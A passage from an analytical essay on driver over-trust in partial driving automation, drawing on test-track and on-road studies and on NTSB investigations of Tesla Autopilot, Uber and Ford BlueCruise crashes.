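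One of the experimenters was Mikael Ljung Aust, the Volvo specialist who said some people seem unable to help trusting the car. His remark fits these results well.

### Whether the drivers had followed the instructions

The experimenters' monitoring showed that these drivers had their eyes on the road in the final seconds, and that those who had to keep their hands on the wheel mostly did so. They failed to follow the instruction to intervene when necessary, but a driver can only follow it if she realises that she needs to intervene. Of those who crashed, 77% said they had realised this too late or not at all.

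Earlier in the drive, many of the drivers who crashed had neglected the instruction to supervise continuously, and some had responded slowly to live warnings to pay attention. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an analysis by Tivesten and colleagues (2019) of where participants looked during the preceding 30 minutes. About 70% of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead. Slow responses to the warnings and an unusually fixed gaze were both associated with a higher risk of crashing.

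This earlier neglect may have left them less prepared, but it doesn't fully explain the crashes. They were looking ahead when the object appeared, and about three in ten of them had not shown the pattern of low attention. More than a quarter of the drivers who were looking where they should still crashed, which, by the test proposed earlier, is evidence against neglected instructions as the main cause.

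Every participant had received instructions, so the experiment cannot show how many more would have crashed without them.

### Other explanations for the late response

Pipkorn and colleagues tested whether the drivers who crashed had recognised the object too late. They noted the first visible sign of surprise on the video, such as a change of expression or posture, and then the first steering movement.

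Drivers with high and low trust showed surprise at about the same time, a median of 7.6 and 7.3 seconds respectively before reaching the object. But those with high trust started steering 1.1 seconds before it, compared with 1.9 seconds for those with low trust, a difference of about 16 metres at 70 km/h. Drivers with high trust therefore noticed that something was wrong about as early as the others but acted considerably later, as one would expect if they were waiting for the car to respond.

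Late recognition may still have contributed to the crashes. Among the high-trust drivers, those who crashed tended to show surprise later than those who avoided the object, although the difference was not significant after Pipkorn and colleagues corrected for multiple tests. High trust alone was not enough to cause a crash, since 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers did not crash.

Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that the delay comes from how people predict what they are about to see. As a car approaches an object, the object's image expands, and a person driving manually brakes or steers to stop the expansion. Someone who expects the car to act will tolerate more expansion before acting. They cite a simulator experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues (2019) with adaptive cruise control, which slows the car for traffic ahead. When the system failed without warning, drivers braked later than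 those using ordinary cruise control, who had no reason to expect the car to slow down. The mechanism is plausible, but neither team measured drivers' predictions.

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* gives an explanation that does not depend on trust. When people steer, their gaze guides their hands, and automated steering breaks this link. In an experiment by Navarro and colleagues, drivers with automatic steering were less stable after taking over to avoid an obstacle. This could explain why keeping hands on the wheel made no difference, since resting a hand on a wheel that turns by itself is not steering. However, the low-trust drivers had the same automated steering and none of them crashed, so the broken link might slow everyone down, but it doesn't explain why only some drivers crashed.

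Another possibility is that their minds had wandered. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* points out that this can happen unintentionally when supervision is monotonous, and that drivers need time to regain awareness of their surroundings. The videos cannot rule out mind-wandering, which would fit Parasuraman and Manzey's attention model. But a driver whose mind had wandered would have no particular reason to say she had expected the car to act.

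Participants rated their trust only after they had crashed or avoided the object, so the outcome may have influenced their answers. A driver who crashed, for example, may have been looking for an excuse. Pipkorn and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the relationship between trust and response as an association, not a cause.

Their figures on expectations are also somewhat unclear. They report that 74% of the drivers who avoided the object "did expect or were uncertain about" the car intervening, which would mean the expectation was common among drivers who did not crash. But they present the figure as a contrast with the drivers who crashed, so the word "not" may be missing.

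The artificial setting is harder to rule out as an explanation. There was no other traffic, participants knew they were in a study, and a safety driver sat behind them. They may have assumed that the experimenters would not let them hit anything, which would still be misplaced trust, but in the experimenters, not in the automation. Or they may have assumed that hitting a garbage bag did not matter. This is a bit less likely because the crash rate was almost the same for the inflatable car (8 of 30) as for the bag (13 of 46). Pipkorn and colleagues also had no group that drove the same route manually, so some of the crashes might have happened without automation.

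The experiment therefore gives good evidence that drivers can fail to act even when they are watching an obstacle, have their hands on the wheel and have had the automation's relevant limit explained to them. It gives weaker evidence that trust in the automation was the reason, and almost no evidence of how often this happens on ordinary roads.

### What drivers learn from reminders

The test-track drivers used the automation for half an hour. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research organisation, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study drivers who had it for a month.

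Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, observed 14 people who had never used partial driving automation. Each received training and then a 2020 Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot, a partial automation system. At the time, Autopilot monitored drivers' attention by measuring the force they applied to the steering wheel. If it detected too little, it flashed a light and displayed a message to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver did not respond, it played sounds, and finally it slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

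The participants drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot and received 3,858 reminders. Only 72 of these went beyond the initial visual stage, and 16 ended in a lockout. One driver accounted for 12 of the lockouts.

| Week | Initial reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 |

Over the weeks, drivers triggered more initial reminders but let fewer of them escalate, and they responded faster. If they had become more attentive, both initial and escalated reminders should have become rarer. Mueller and colleagues concluded that drivers had learned how the reminder sequence worked and used the gaps in it to do other things.

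The drivers' behavior around the reminders supports this. For reminders that did not escalate, the share of time with both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), a summary of the research, adds that drivers looked away from the road more and spent more time on activities unrelated to driving. Once a reminder stopped, they took their hands off the wheel again sooner. IIHS president David Harkey said drivers had learned that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

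At least some drivers learned to satisfy the reminder without properly supervising the car. In 126 cases they used a knee or another part of the body instead of their hands. In a log that recorded only their responses, they would appear to obey the reminder even while they broke the standing instruction to watch the road.

But a reminder was a poor sign of inattention. In about half of the initial reminders where the coders could see the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel when the reminder began. The same was true of eight of the nine lockouts they could check. Tesla users quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* also complained about getting reminders to hold the wheel when they were already holding it. Drivers who receive many such reminders may reasonably come to treat them as requests to nudge the wheel, because that is the literal instruction.

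Mueller and colleagues coded only the reminders and the ten seconds before and after each one, and they could not code the driver's gaze for about a third of the initial reminders. Their results therefore describe how drivers behaved around reminders, not how attentive they were for the whole month. They also did not test how well the drivers would have responded to a hazard. IIHS says the effect on safety is hard to measure, because shorter lapses are individually safer but may become so frequent that the attention between them is of little use.

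### Distraction over four weeks

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, sampled whole drives on limited-access roads, so their study is a better guide to drivers' general behaviour. They lent 29 people a Volvo S90 for four weeks. Its Pilot Assist system steered and controlled speed but required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. The researchers measured how often drivers did things that needed their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming.

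They analysed three groups separately because Volvo updated the software twice during the study. The table gives the percentage of driving time each group spent on these activities.

| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1 | 5.7 | 16.8 | 18.8 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8 | 7.4 | 9.6 | 24.7 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2 | 31.8 | 18.7 | 33.7 |

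Groups A and B were initially less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but in the second fortnight they were more distracted with it. This looks like growing complacency, as IIHS suggests, but the data are limited. In that fortnight, the ten drivers in group A used Pilot Assist for a total of only about an hour, and the ten in group B for about 36 minutes. The rise in distraction was statistically significant for group B but not for group A.

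In an earlier study, ten drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as at the beginning, Ian Reagan said in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. Reagan and colleagues explain that the study used an earlier version of group A's data, so it is not independent support.

Group B's drivers almost always followed the rule that the car could monitor, keeping a hand on the wheel while using Pilot Assist, but this did not keep their attention on the road. In the second fortnight they spent nearly a quarter of the time on other activities, mostly eating and grooming.

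Group C was distracted from the start, and its training had been different. The researchers had given groups A and B an overview based largely on Volvo's own material, which emphasised the system's limits, but had emphasised its benefits to group C. If the training made the difference, being told about the limits did restrain people for a while. But the study cannot separate the effect of training from the effects of other differences between the groups. Group C had newer software, which included stronger reminders to hold the wheel, and the researchers had recruited its members because they drove a lot on highways. They also used Pilot Assist for about 26 hours in total, far more than the other groups.

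Neither on-road study shows that trust caused the changes. The researchers measured what drivers did and interpreted it as "complacency". Reagan and colleagues surveyed drivers' attitudes to technology before and after the four weeks, but did not include the answers in their analysis of distraction. The drivers may have come to trust the car more, or their trust may not have changed and they may have learned that they could eat while driving without consequences.

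### Where trust predicts behaviour

Trust predicts some of what drivers do. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), a driving-simulator study, found that people who trusted the automation more monitored it less. On the test track, higher trust was associated with later steering and with crashing. In both cases, it is hard to establish that trust came first.

Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) manipulated trust by varying how they introduced an automated driving system. Pipkorn and colleagues report that higher trust led to more collisions. The introductions may also have changed what people knew about the system, so this is not a pure test of trust, but it avoids the problem of asking people about their trust after a crash.

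Trust is a poorer guide to whether people use the automation at all. An LSE (London School of Economics) blog post describes one group of Autopilot users who had low trust and found it stressful not to know when the car might behave unexpectedly, but kept using it. Another group had similar problems but learned to anticipate them and prepare a response, and their trust stayed the same or increased. High trust in that group partly reflected confidence that they could cope when the car failed. A questionnaire that measures only how much someone trusts the system may not distinguish these drivers from people who expect it never to fail. This could be one reason why so many of the high-trust drivers on the test track avoided the obstacle.

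Pipkorn and colleagues recommend designing partial automation so that drivers trust it less, but not so little that they turn it off. They suggest that drivers would probably steer more, and trust the car less, if it kept to its lane less precisely. They also expect that drivers would have responded earlier if they had been warned in the same situation, but they did not test this. There is some evidence that reminders help when ignoring them has consequences. In an experiment by Llaneras and colleagues (2017), drivers who ignored reminders to look at the road had to put their hands on the wheel. With this system, drivers intervened more successfully when the car later drifted out of its lane without warning.

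## Tesla Autopilot and the Uber test car: crashes from 2016 to 2019

The NTSB, an independent US agency that determines the probable cause of transport accidents, investigated four crashes of Teslas on Autopilot and one of an Uber test car that happened between 2016 and 2019. Unlike the test-track experimenters, who knew what they had told each driver and could ask about trust afterwards, investigators of a fatal crash usually have to rely on the car's data, the wreckage and other people's recollections. The NTSB's reports still describe in detail what several of these drivers did in the minutes before they crashed. The agency doesn't assign fault, and by law nobody can use its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

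### Williston, 2016

The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) concerns a 40-year-old man driving a Tesla Model S on a divided highway near Williston, Florida. A truck coming the other way turned left across his path. The car hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath it, which sheared off the roof and killed him.

It was a clear afternoon, and the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds. The Tesla driver's last recorded action was to raise his cruising speed to 74 mph, almost two minutes before the impact. He did not brake or steer. Autopilot did not detect the truck, so it did not slow the car, the collision warning did not sound and the automatic emergency braking did not activate. Tesla had not designed these systems to recognise crossing traffic. The federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway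 Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), surveyed a dozen manufacturers and found none that had.

The driver therefore received no warning about the truck, but the car had displayed seven messages during the trip telling him to hold the wheel. It followed six of them with a chime and never reached the second, louder chime. He used Autopilot for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and in that time the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The longest period without his hands on the wheel was nearly six minutes.

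Tesla said in the owner's manual that Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, was only for highways and limited-access roads "with a fully attentive driver", and that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel at all times. The road at Williston was not limited-access, since local roads joined it directly, but Tesla's software classed it as a "preferred roadway" and would have let the driver use Autopilot there at up to 90 mph.

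The NTSB found no sign that he was tired, and tests for alcohol and drugs were negative. It found no evidence that he had been using a phone or laptop, but the crash had damaged his phone and one of his laptops too badly for investigators to be sure. It concluded that he had not been paying attention to driving, but it could not determine why.

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB first listed the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with "the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It added that Autopilot's "operational design" had contributed to this over-reliance. The design had permitted the car driver to disengage from driving for long periods and to use the system "in ways inconsistent with guidance and warnings from the manufacturer".

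### Mountain View, 2018

Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer, was driving his Tesla Model X to work on 23 March 2018. On his route through Mountain View, California, the highway divides at a "gore", a paved triangle between the through lanes and an exit lane, with a concrete barrier at its far end. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) gives this sequence of events.

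About 5.9 seconds before impact, Autopilot steered left into the gore. Two seconds later it no longer detected the car it had been following, so it accelerated towards the 75 mph Huang had set. The car hit the crash cushion in front of the barrier at about 71 mph. The collision warning and emergency braking did not respond, because Tesla had not designed them to detect such an object. Huang did not brake or steer, although nothing blocked his view.

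The car gave no alert as it left the lane. Autopilot was on for the last 19 minutes of the trip, and in that time the car showed Huang two reminders to hold the wheel, one of which escalated to a chime. It gave no reminders in the final 15 minutes, although his hands came off the wheel several times for more than ten seconds. The software allowed up to three minutes with hands off the wheel in these conditions.

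A game was open on Huang's phone at the time, and the phone's data use was consistent with online play. The NTSB could not establish whether he was holding the phone. According to the phone's logs, the game had been active during his morning drive every day that week.

The evidence that the driver knew the rules is stronger for Huang than for the driver at Williston. Before enabling Autosteer, a Tesla owner saw an on-screen instruction to use it only if he would pay attention to the road, keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over at any time. The car repeated part of this instruction whenever he switched Autopilot on. Huang's wife remembered that someone had told her husband to keep his hands on the wheel.

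Huang also knew about the fault, and had told his family and a friend that Autopilot steered towards this gore. Four days before the crash, he texted the friend that Autopilot had "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". The NTSB found two similar incidents in the car's data that appeared to have happened near the same place, one of them on the day of that text. Both times, Huang had his hands on the wheel and corrected the steering within two seconds.

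These two incidents support the instruction explanation unusually directly. When the driver followed the rule to watch the road with his hands on the wheel, he caught what seems to have been the same fault, so he would probably have caught it again if he had been following the rule.

Huang's earlier complaints about Autopilot are harder to reconcile with over-trust. In the Berlin experiments, people who had seen the aid fail trusted it less and seldom followed its later mistake. Huang had seen Autopilot fail, yet he was very likely playing a game as he approached the same gore. He may have distrusted Autopilot at that spot but trusted it elsewhere, and lost track of where he was. He may also have been confident that he would catch the error again, like the Autopilot users who had learned to anticipate its problems. The data are not sufficient to distinguish between these possibilities.

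This time the NTSB's statement of probable cause began with Autopilot "steering the sport utility vehicle into a highway gore area" because of its limitations, then cited Huang's failure to respond. The NTSB attributed that failure to "distraction likely from a cell phone game application and overreliance" on Autopilot. It also found that the car's ineffective monitoring had "facilitated the driver's complacency and inattentiveness". An unrepaired crash cushion also contributed to Huang's death. Another driver had hit it 11 days earlier, at over 75 mph, and survived. The NTSB concluded that Huang would most likely have lived if California had repaired it.

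The NTSB compared this crash with Williston and two others. In Culver City, California, in January 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot was following a car that changed lanes to avoid a parked fire truck. The Tesla accelerated and hit the truck at 31 mph. The collision warning sounded about half a second before impact, too late for the driver to act, so the crash can hardly be blamed on an ignored warning. In Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019, a Tesla drove under a trailer that was crossing its path, as had happened at Williston almost three years earlier, and the driver died. In both cases, the NTSB cited inattention and over-reliance, and also criticised a design that let drivers disengage from driving.

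### A paid operator in Tempe

Private owners may not read the manual, and nobody supervises them. Uber had neither excuse, since it was paying someone to watch the road when its test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental system meant to do all the driving. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) records that Herzberg, who was 49, was crossing outside a crosswalk.

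The software failed in a way its developers could have foreseen. According to Fortune (2019), Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers. The system tracked Herzberg but did not identify her as a pedestrian. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) reports that Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking and prevented Uber's own system from braking hard in an emergency, relying on the operator instead. Volvo later ran 20 simulations, apparently with its braking system working, and the car avoided the crash in 17.

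Uber's rules forbade operators to use their phones while driving. The operator had been at the wheel for about 19 minutes and had streamed a television show on her phone throughout the trip. According to Bus & Motorcoach News, video from inside the car showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for an extended period. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

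The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone had visually distracted her throughout the trip. It also listed Uber's "ineffective oversight of vehicle operators" and lack of "adequate mechanisms for addressing operators' automation complacency" among the contributing factors, and traced both to a poor safety culture.

The NTSB's finding on complacency was about Uber's failure to guard against a tendency that research had already documented, not about the operator's state of mind. The operator's conduct does count as complacency, since watching a television show would fall short of almost any standard of checking. But that doesn't show that she trusted the car. Her job existed because the system was unfinished. She may have concluded after many uneventful trips that the car could cope, or she may have been bored and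 thought nobody would find out.

Visual Expert calls the NTSB's conclusions "highly surprising". The board had accepted that people are poor at monitoring automation, and research had found that even short sessions reduce vigilance and slow reactions. Yet the board named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause and listed Uber's failings only as contributing factors. The objection is a good one regarding Uber's responsibility, because a company that removes the automatic braking and relies on human vigilance has chosen a weak safeguard. It is less convincing as an account of this operator's behaviour. A vigilance decrement develops while someone is trying to watch, and she was looking at her phone throughout the trip. Her case is closer to an ordinary breach of a rule that her employer did little to enforce.

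### Tesla's argument and the case against it

After the Mountain View crash, Tesla said that it could only have happened if Huang "was not paying attention to the road", as quoted in The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*. The implied argument is that Tesla told drivers Autopilot had limits and that they must keep watching the road, and had them accept these terms before they used it. On this view, a driver who watched the road would have had time to act, so Huang caused the crash by breaching the terms and not watching.

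Much of this is right. The owner's manual for Huang's car had more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's limitations, and his two earlier corrections suggest that he could have prevented the crash by paying attention. Tesla also had some support from the regulator, NHTSA, which investigated Autopilot after the Williston crash and closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect. One reason was that the industry's emergency braking systems could not reliably handle crossing traffic either.

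Christopher Hart, a member of the NTSB's board, set out the opposing case in a statement attached to the Williston report. He wrote that very few owners read the manual, and those who do may forget it or not follow it. Many who are impressed by the car will experiment to test its limits. The rule was also ambiguous, because the road at Williston was arguably a "highway". He also criticised the name "Autopilot". Airline pilots know they still have a crucial role when an autopilot is flying, but the public may conclude from the name that they need not pay attention.

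Hart's point about the name is plausible, but it is a conjecture about drivers in general. The NTSB had no evidence of what the Williston driver took the name to mean. The conjecture fits Huang poorly, because he watched videos about Autopilot in his spare time, belonged to an owners' group and had experienced Autopilot's errors himself.

The criticism of the car's design has better support. Tesla knew which roads Autopilot was meant for, and its software could identify the type of road the car was on, but Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on almost any road with clear lane markings. In 2017 the NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to restrict their systems to the conditions they were designed for, and to find better ways to detect whether the driver is engaged. By 2020, only Tesla of the six had not officially responded to the second request.

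The force on the steering wheel also shows little about where the driver is looking. In the version used at Williston, a driver could restart the warning sequence any number of times by touching the wheel. Some drivers in the month-long study of Autopilot learned to stop the reminders this way, though nobody could test whether the drivers who crashed had learned to do the same.

After Williston, Tesla reduced the time that drivers could keep their hands off the wheel and locked them out of Autopilot after three warnings. Shortening the time further might not have helped at Mountain View. A United Nations body had by then adopted a rule that required a warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel, but Huang's last hands-off period began only about six seconds before the impact, so even that rule would not have produced a warning in time. A camera that tracked his eyes might have warned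 him soon enough.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Tesla focuses on whether the crash would have happened if the driver had obeyed, and at Mountain View it probably would not have. Hart and the NTSB asked why drivers disobey and whether a company should expect it. A driver's disobedience can cause a crash and still be something the manufacturer should have foreseen and made harder.

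### The Key Largo verdict and the recall

A jury weighed both arguments in the Benavides case. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely hurt. The driver, George McGee, admitted he had dropped his phone and was looking for it. He was also pressing the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot's control of the car's speed.

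These facts strongly favoured Tesla, which argued that McGee alone was responsible. The plaintiffs agreed that he had been careless, but argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let people use it on roads it was not designed for.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

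The percentages reflect the jury's judgement about responsibility, so they don't measure how much each explanation contributed to the crash. The verdict shows that a jury can accept that a driver plainly broke the rules and still hold the manufacturer partly liable for how it designed and sold the system.

In 2020 the NTSB criticised NHTSA for failing to investigate thoroughly how drivers misused Autopilot, and urged it to look again. After a longer investigation, NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla therefore recalled about two million cars in December 2023 for a software update that added alerts and further checks on the driver. In April 2024, after crashes in cars that had received the update, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it was adequate.

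### What investigators can know about trust

The NTSB said it could not determine why the driver in the Williston crash was inattentive, but in its statement of probable cause it attributed the inattention to over-reliance.

The two can be reconciled by reading "overreliance" as a description of behaviour. The driver left the steering to the car for most of the trip, on a road where Tesla advised against it. The car recorded this before the crash, so the NTSB did not infer overreliance from the crash alone. But on this reading the term explains very little, because leaving the driving to the car is almost the same as not paying attention to the road.

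Over-reliance can explain the driver's inattention only if the term covers what he believed, and nobody had measured that. The NTSB concluded that he "either did not know of or did not heed the guidance in the manual". If he did not know of it, he may have overestimated the car, but he may also have known of it and ignored it for any number of reasons. He may have been willing to take risks whatever he thought of Autopilot, since his driving record included eight speeding violations in about five years and he was 9 mph over the limit when he crashed.

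The outcome also affects which drivers get investigated. The NTSB examined drivers who had crashed and had no comparable data on those who behaved the same way and arrived safely. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much this behaviour raises the risk. The Williston driver may have been unusual. He let six of his seven reminders go on to a chime, whereas drivers in the month-long study of Autopilot let only about 2% of theirs go beyond the visual stage. However, those drivers had later software, which locked them out if they ignored the reminders for long enough.

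Tesla was better placed to make such a comparison, because it collected data from its whole fleet. When the NTSB asked for any studies of how drivers behaved on Autopilot, Tesla's lawyer replied, "we don't have any data analysis on user habits".

Drivers who survive can describe what they were thinking. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to warn him and brake. That is what the over-trust explanation predicts, and he may well have been sincere. But this account also made him look better than the alternative, that he had taken his eyes off the road without caring what happened.

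A crash in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 shows how unreliable these accounts can be. The driver said the system had been driving, but according to the NTSB's preliminary findings, he had overridden it with the accelerator. He may have been making an excuse, or he may have believed that the car was in control. Investigators could check his account of the controls against the car's data, but the data don't record what he expected the car to do.

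A driver's statements before a crash are better evidence than statements made afterward, because the driver does not yet have a crash to explain. Huang's text message is the only such statement in these cases, and it shows he knew that Autopilot could steer him into the barrier.

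## The Ford BlueCruise crashes of 2024

After its Tesla investigations, the NTSB criticised Autopilot for judging drivers' attention by the force of their hands on the steering wheel. Ford's partial automation system, BlueCruise, uses a camera to track the driver's eyes instead. In early 2024, two drivers using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles eight days apart, both at more than 70 mph and without braking. Three people died in the crashes. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) covers both crashes and has much better evidence of where the drivers were looking than any available for the Tesla crashes.

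### How BlueCruise judges attention

BlueCruise combines adaptive cruise control with steering that keeps the car centered in its lane. Drivers must keep their hands on the wheel except in "Blue Zones", limited-access highways that meet Ford's criteria. There they may take their hands off, but they must still watch the road and be ready to take over.

A camera on the steering column follows the driver's eyes and head. The software assigns her gaze to a zone, such as the windshield, the central screen or the footwells, and counts her as attentive only when she looks at the windshield. If she looks elsewhere for five continuous seconds, the car displays an alert, usually with a chime. If she still does not look up, the alerts become more urgent, and finally the car slows to about 6 mph or stops.

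The five-second count restarts whenever the camera detects the driver looking ahead, even for 0.2 seconds, so she could in principle look away about 96% of the time without receiving an alert.

Both crashes involved stationary vehicles. Ford designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles above 65 mph, because the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a car, and sudden braking would endanger the traffic behind. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, could have responded, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems to do so for a stationary vehicle at night and at high speed. The driver was therefore the only safeguard likely to work in either crash.

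### San Antonio, 24 February 2024

A 44-year-old man was driving a Ford Mustang Mach-E to Houston on Interstate 10 at 9:48 p.m., following the central screen's directions to a charging station. The road was straight, dry and lit, with little traffic. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the centre lane ahead. The NTSB could not establish why, but the Honda's driver probably had a blood alcohol level nearly four times the legal limit. At least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on.

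The Ford was traveling at about 75 mph in a 70 mph zone. The table combines the car's records with the NTSB's calculation of how far ahead the driver could see.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 | Alert with chime, after at least 5 seconds of looking away |
| 12 | The Honda comes into the line of sight |
| 8 | Second alert with chime, after at least 5 seconds of looking away |
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Driver looks at the central screen |
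| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Screen |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Screen |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road |
| 0 | Impact at 74.7 mph, with no braking or steering by driver or car |

The second alert means he was already looking away when the Honda came into view, and he kept looking away for about four seconds. In the last five seconds, he looked at the road for a total of one second, but the software rated him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, although most of the first long glance fell just before that period.

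The Honda's driver died. The Ford driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." Two weeks later, he told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention and did not recall any alerts.

The instruction explanation fits this crash well. Ford instructed drivers in its manual to keep their eyes on the road at all times, and the Ford driver would probably have avoided the Honda if he had done so. Another driver had just changed lanes to get around it. The Ford driver also had far more time than the attentive drivers on the Swedish test track, who had about three seconds.

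He presumably looked up after each of the two alerts, since neither seems to have escalated, so it is less accurate to say that he ignored them. Earlier in the trip, he had also responded within two seconds to two alerts to hold the wheel. He seems to have done what each alert literally required and then gone back to the screen, much like the Tesla drivers who learned to nudge the steering wheel. The two later alerts were also reminders to supervise the car, not warnings about the Honda, and a driver who over-trusts the car may see little reason to do more than silence them.

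Brief glances at the road are less reliable than watching it continuously, especially when hazards are rare. The NTSB cites research in which people could detect a hazard in less than half a second of driving footage when half the clips contained one. In an experiment by Kosovicheva and colleagues (2022), only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, and people who saw the clips briefly missed it 57% of the time. Hazards are also rare on a quiet highway, so a driver can look at the road and still fail to notice one, much as the Berlin participants opened every reading without taking it in.

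The NTSB found that the driver was distracted because of "overreliance on and complacency with the vehicle's automation". It based this on his glances, the alerts, and evidence that he understood what BlueCruise could and could not do. He had bought the car new, driven it almost 12,000 miles and shown knowledge of the system when he spoke to Ford. This familiarity is ambiguous evidence, because it might have made him complacent, but if he understood the system's limits, he had less reason to expect it to stop for the Honda.

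The NTSB defines over-reliance in this report as using an automated system without properly monitoring it, or in situations it was not designed for. As at Williston, the term describes the driver's behaviour but does little to explain it.

The automation must have played some part, though. Few people would look away for five seconds at 75 mph in a car they had to steer themselves, so the driver was relying on BlueCruise to stay in the lane, which it did well. We can't show that he over-trusted it without knowing whether he also expected it to stop for a stationary car, and he declined through his lawyer to be interviewed by the NTSB. On an almost empty highway, he may not have thought about stationary cars at all.

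### Philadelphia, 3 March 2024

At 3:16 a.m., a 23-year-old woman was driving another Mach-E on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. They were in a work zone with a speed limit of 45 mph, though no crew was there. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72 mph and pushed it into the Prius. The drivers of the Prius and the Elantra died; one was standing beside the Elantra and the other was getting out of it.

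The Ford driver told police that she had been drinking. The NTSB estimated from a hospital test that her blood alcohol level at the time of the crash was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. Her blood also contained THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis, but the NTSB could not tell how recently she had used it.

She had switched to hands-free driving less than a minute and a half before the crash. An alert 26 seconds before impact shows that she had looked away for at least five seconds. But the software recorded with high confidence that her eyes were on the road throughout the last five seconds.

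The camera also took one photograph, two seconds before impact. It shows the driver sitting upright with her eyes open, facing forward, and holding a dark object shaped like a phone in her left hand at the top of the steering wheel. To test the software, investigators asked another person to sit in the same position in the same model of car and look at a phone held in the same place. The software consistently classified him as looking at the windshield. Because the camera faces the driver from the steering column, it cannot detect an object held between the wheel and the windshield.

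The NTSB therefore concluded that she was probably using her phone. Phone records show no call or text at the moment of the crash, but she might have been using an app. Investigators could not examine the phone, so they could show only that the driver monitoring would have allowed her to use it.

At 71 mph, the driver might not have avoided the Elantra even if she had been watching the road. It would have been in view for about five seconds at most, and possibly less, because a Hyundai Genesis ahead of her had just swerved around the stopped cars and might have hidden them until then. Her car's sensors first registered the Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, at the lowest level of confidence. At 45 mph, she would have had nearly eight seconds, which the NTSB thinks would have been enough for an attentive driver to at least begin to avoid it.

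She was drunk, driving 27 mph over the limit and probably using a phone, so she broke more rules than the San Antonio driver, but those rules apply in any car. She might well have hit the Elantra at 72 mph without BlueCruise, in which case the crash would not be an automation-induced error. BlueCruise most plausibly contributed by steering while she held the phone and letting her do so at that speed, though nobody can say how she would have driven without it.

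The case for over-trust is weaker here than in San Antonio. The NTSB inferred over-reliance partly from how the driver held the phone, which it took to be a way of avoiding alerts, but she may just have found that position convenient. The investigators could not determine how familiar she was with BlueCruise, yet they write elsewhere in the report that lack of familiarity was not a factor in either crash. She told police that the car was in "auto drive" mode, which could mean that she thought it was driving itself or could just be a loose name for the feature.

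Her impairment also complicates the explanation based on instructions, because she was in no state to follow an instruction to supervise. Ford designed the monitoring system to recognise distraction, not intoxication, so it could not detect her impairment.

### When an instruction counts as given

After the Williston crash, Christopher Hart of the NTSB argued that very few owners read the manual. In the BlueCruise case, the NTSB found that Ford's manual did not specifically disclose the system's difficulty with stationary vehicles, so even owners who read it may not have learned of the problem.

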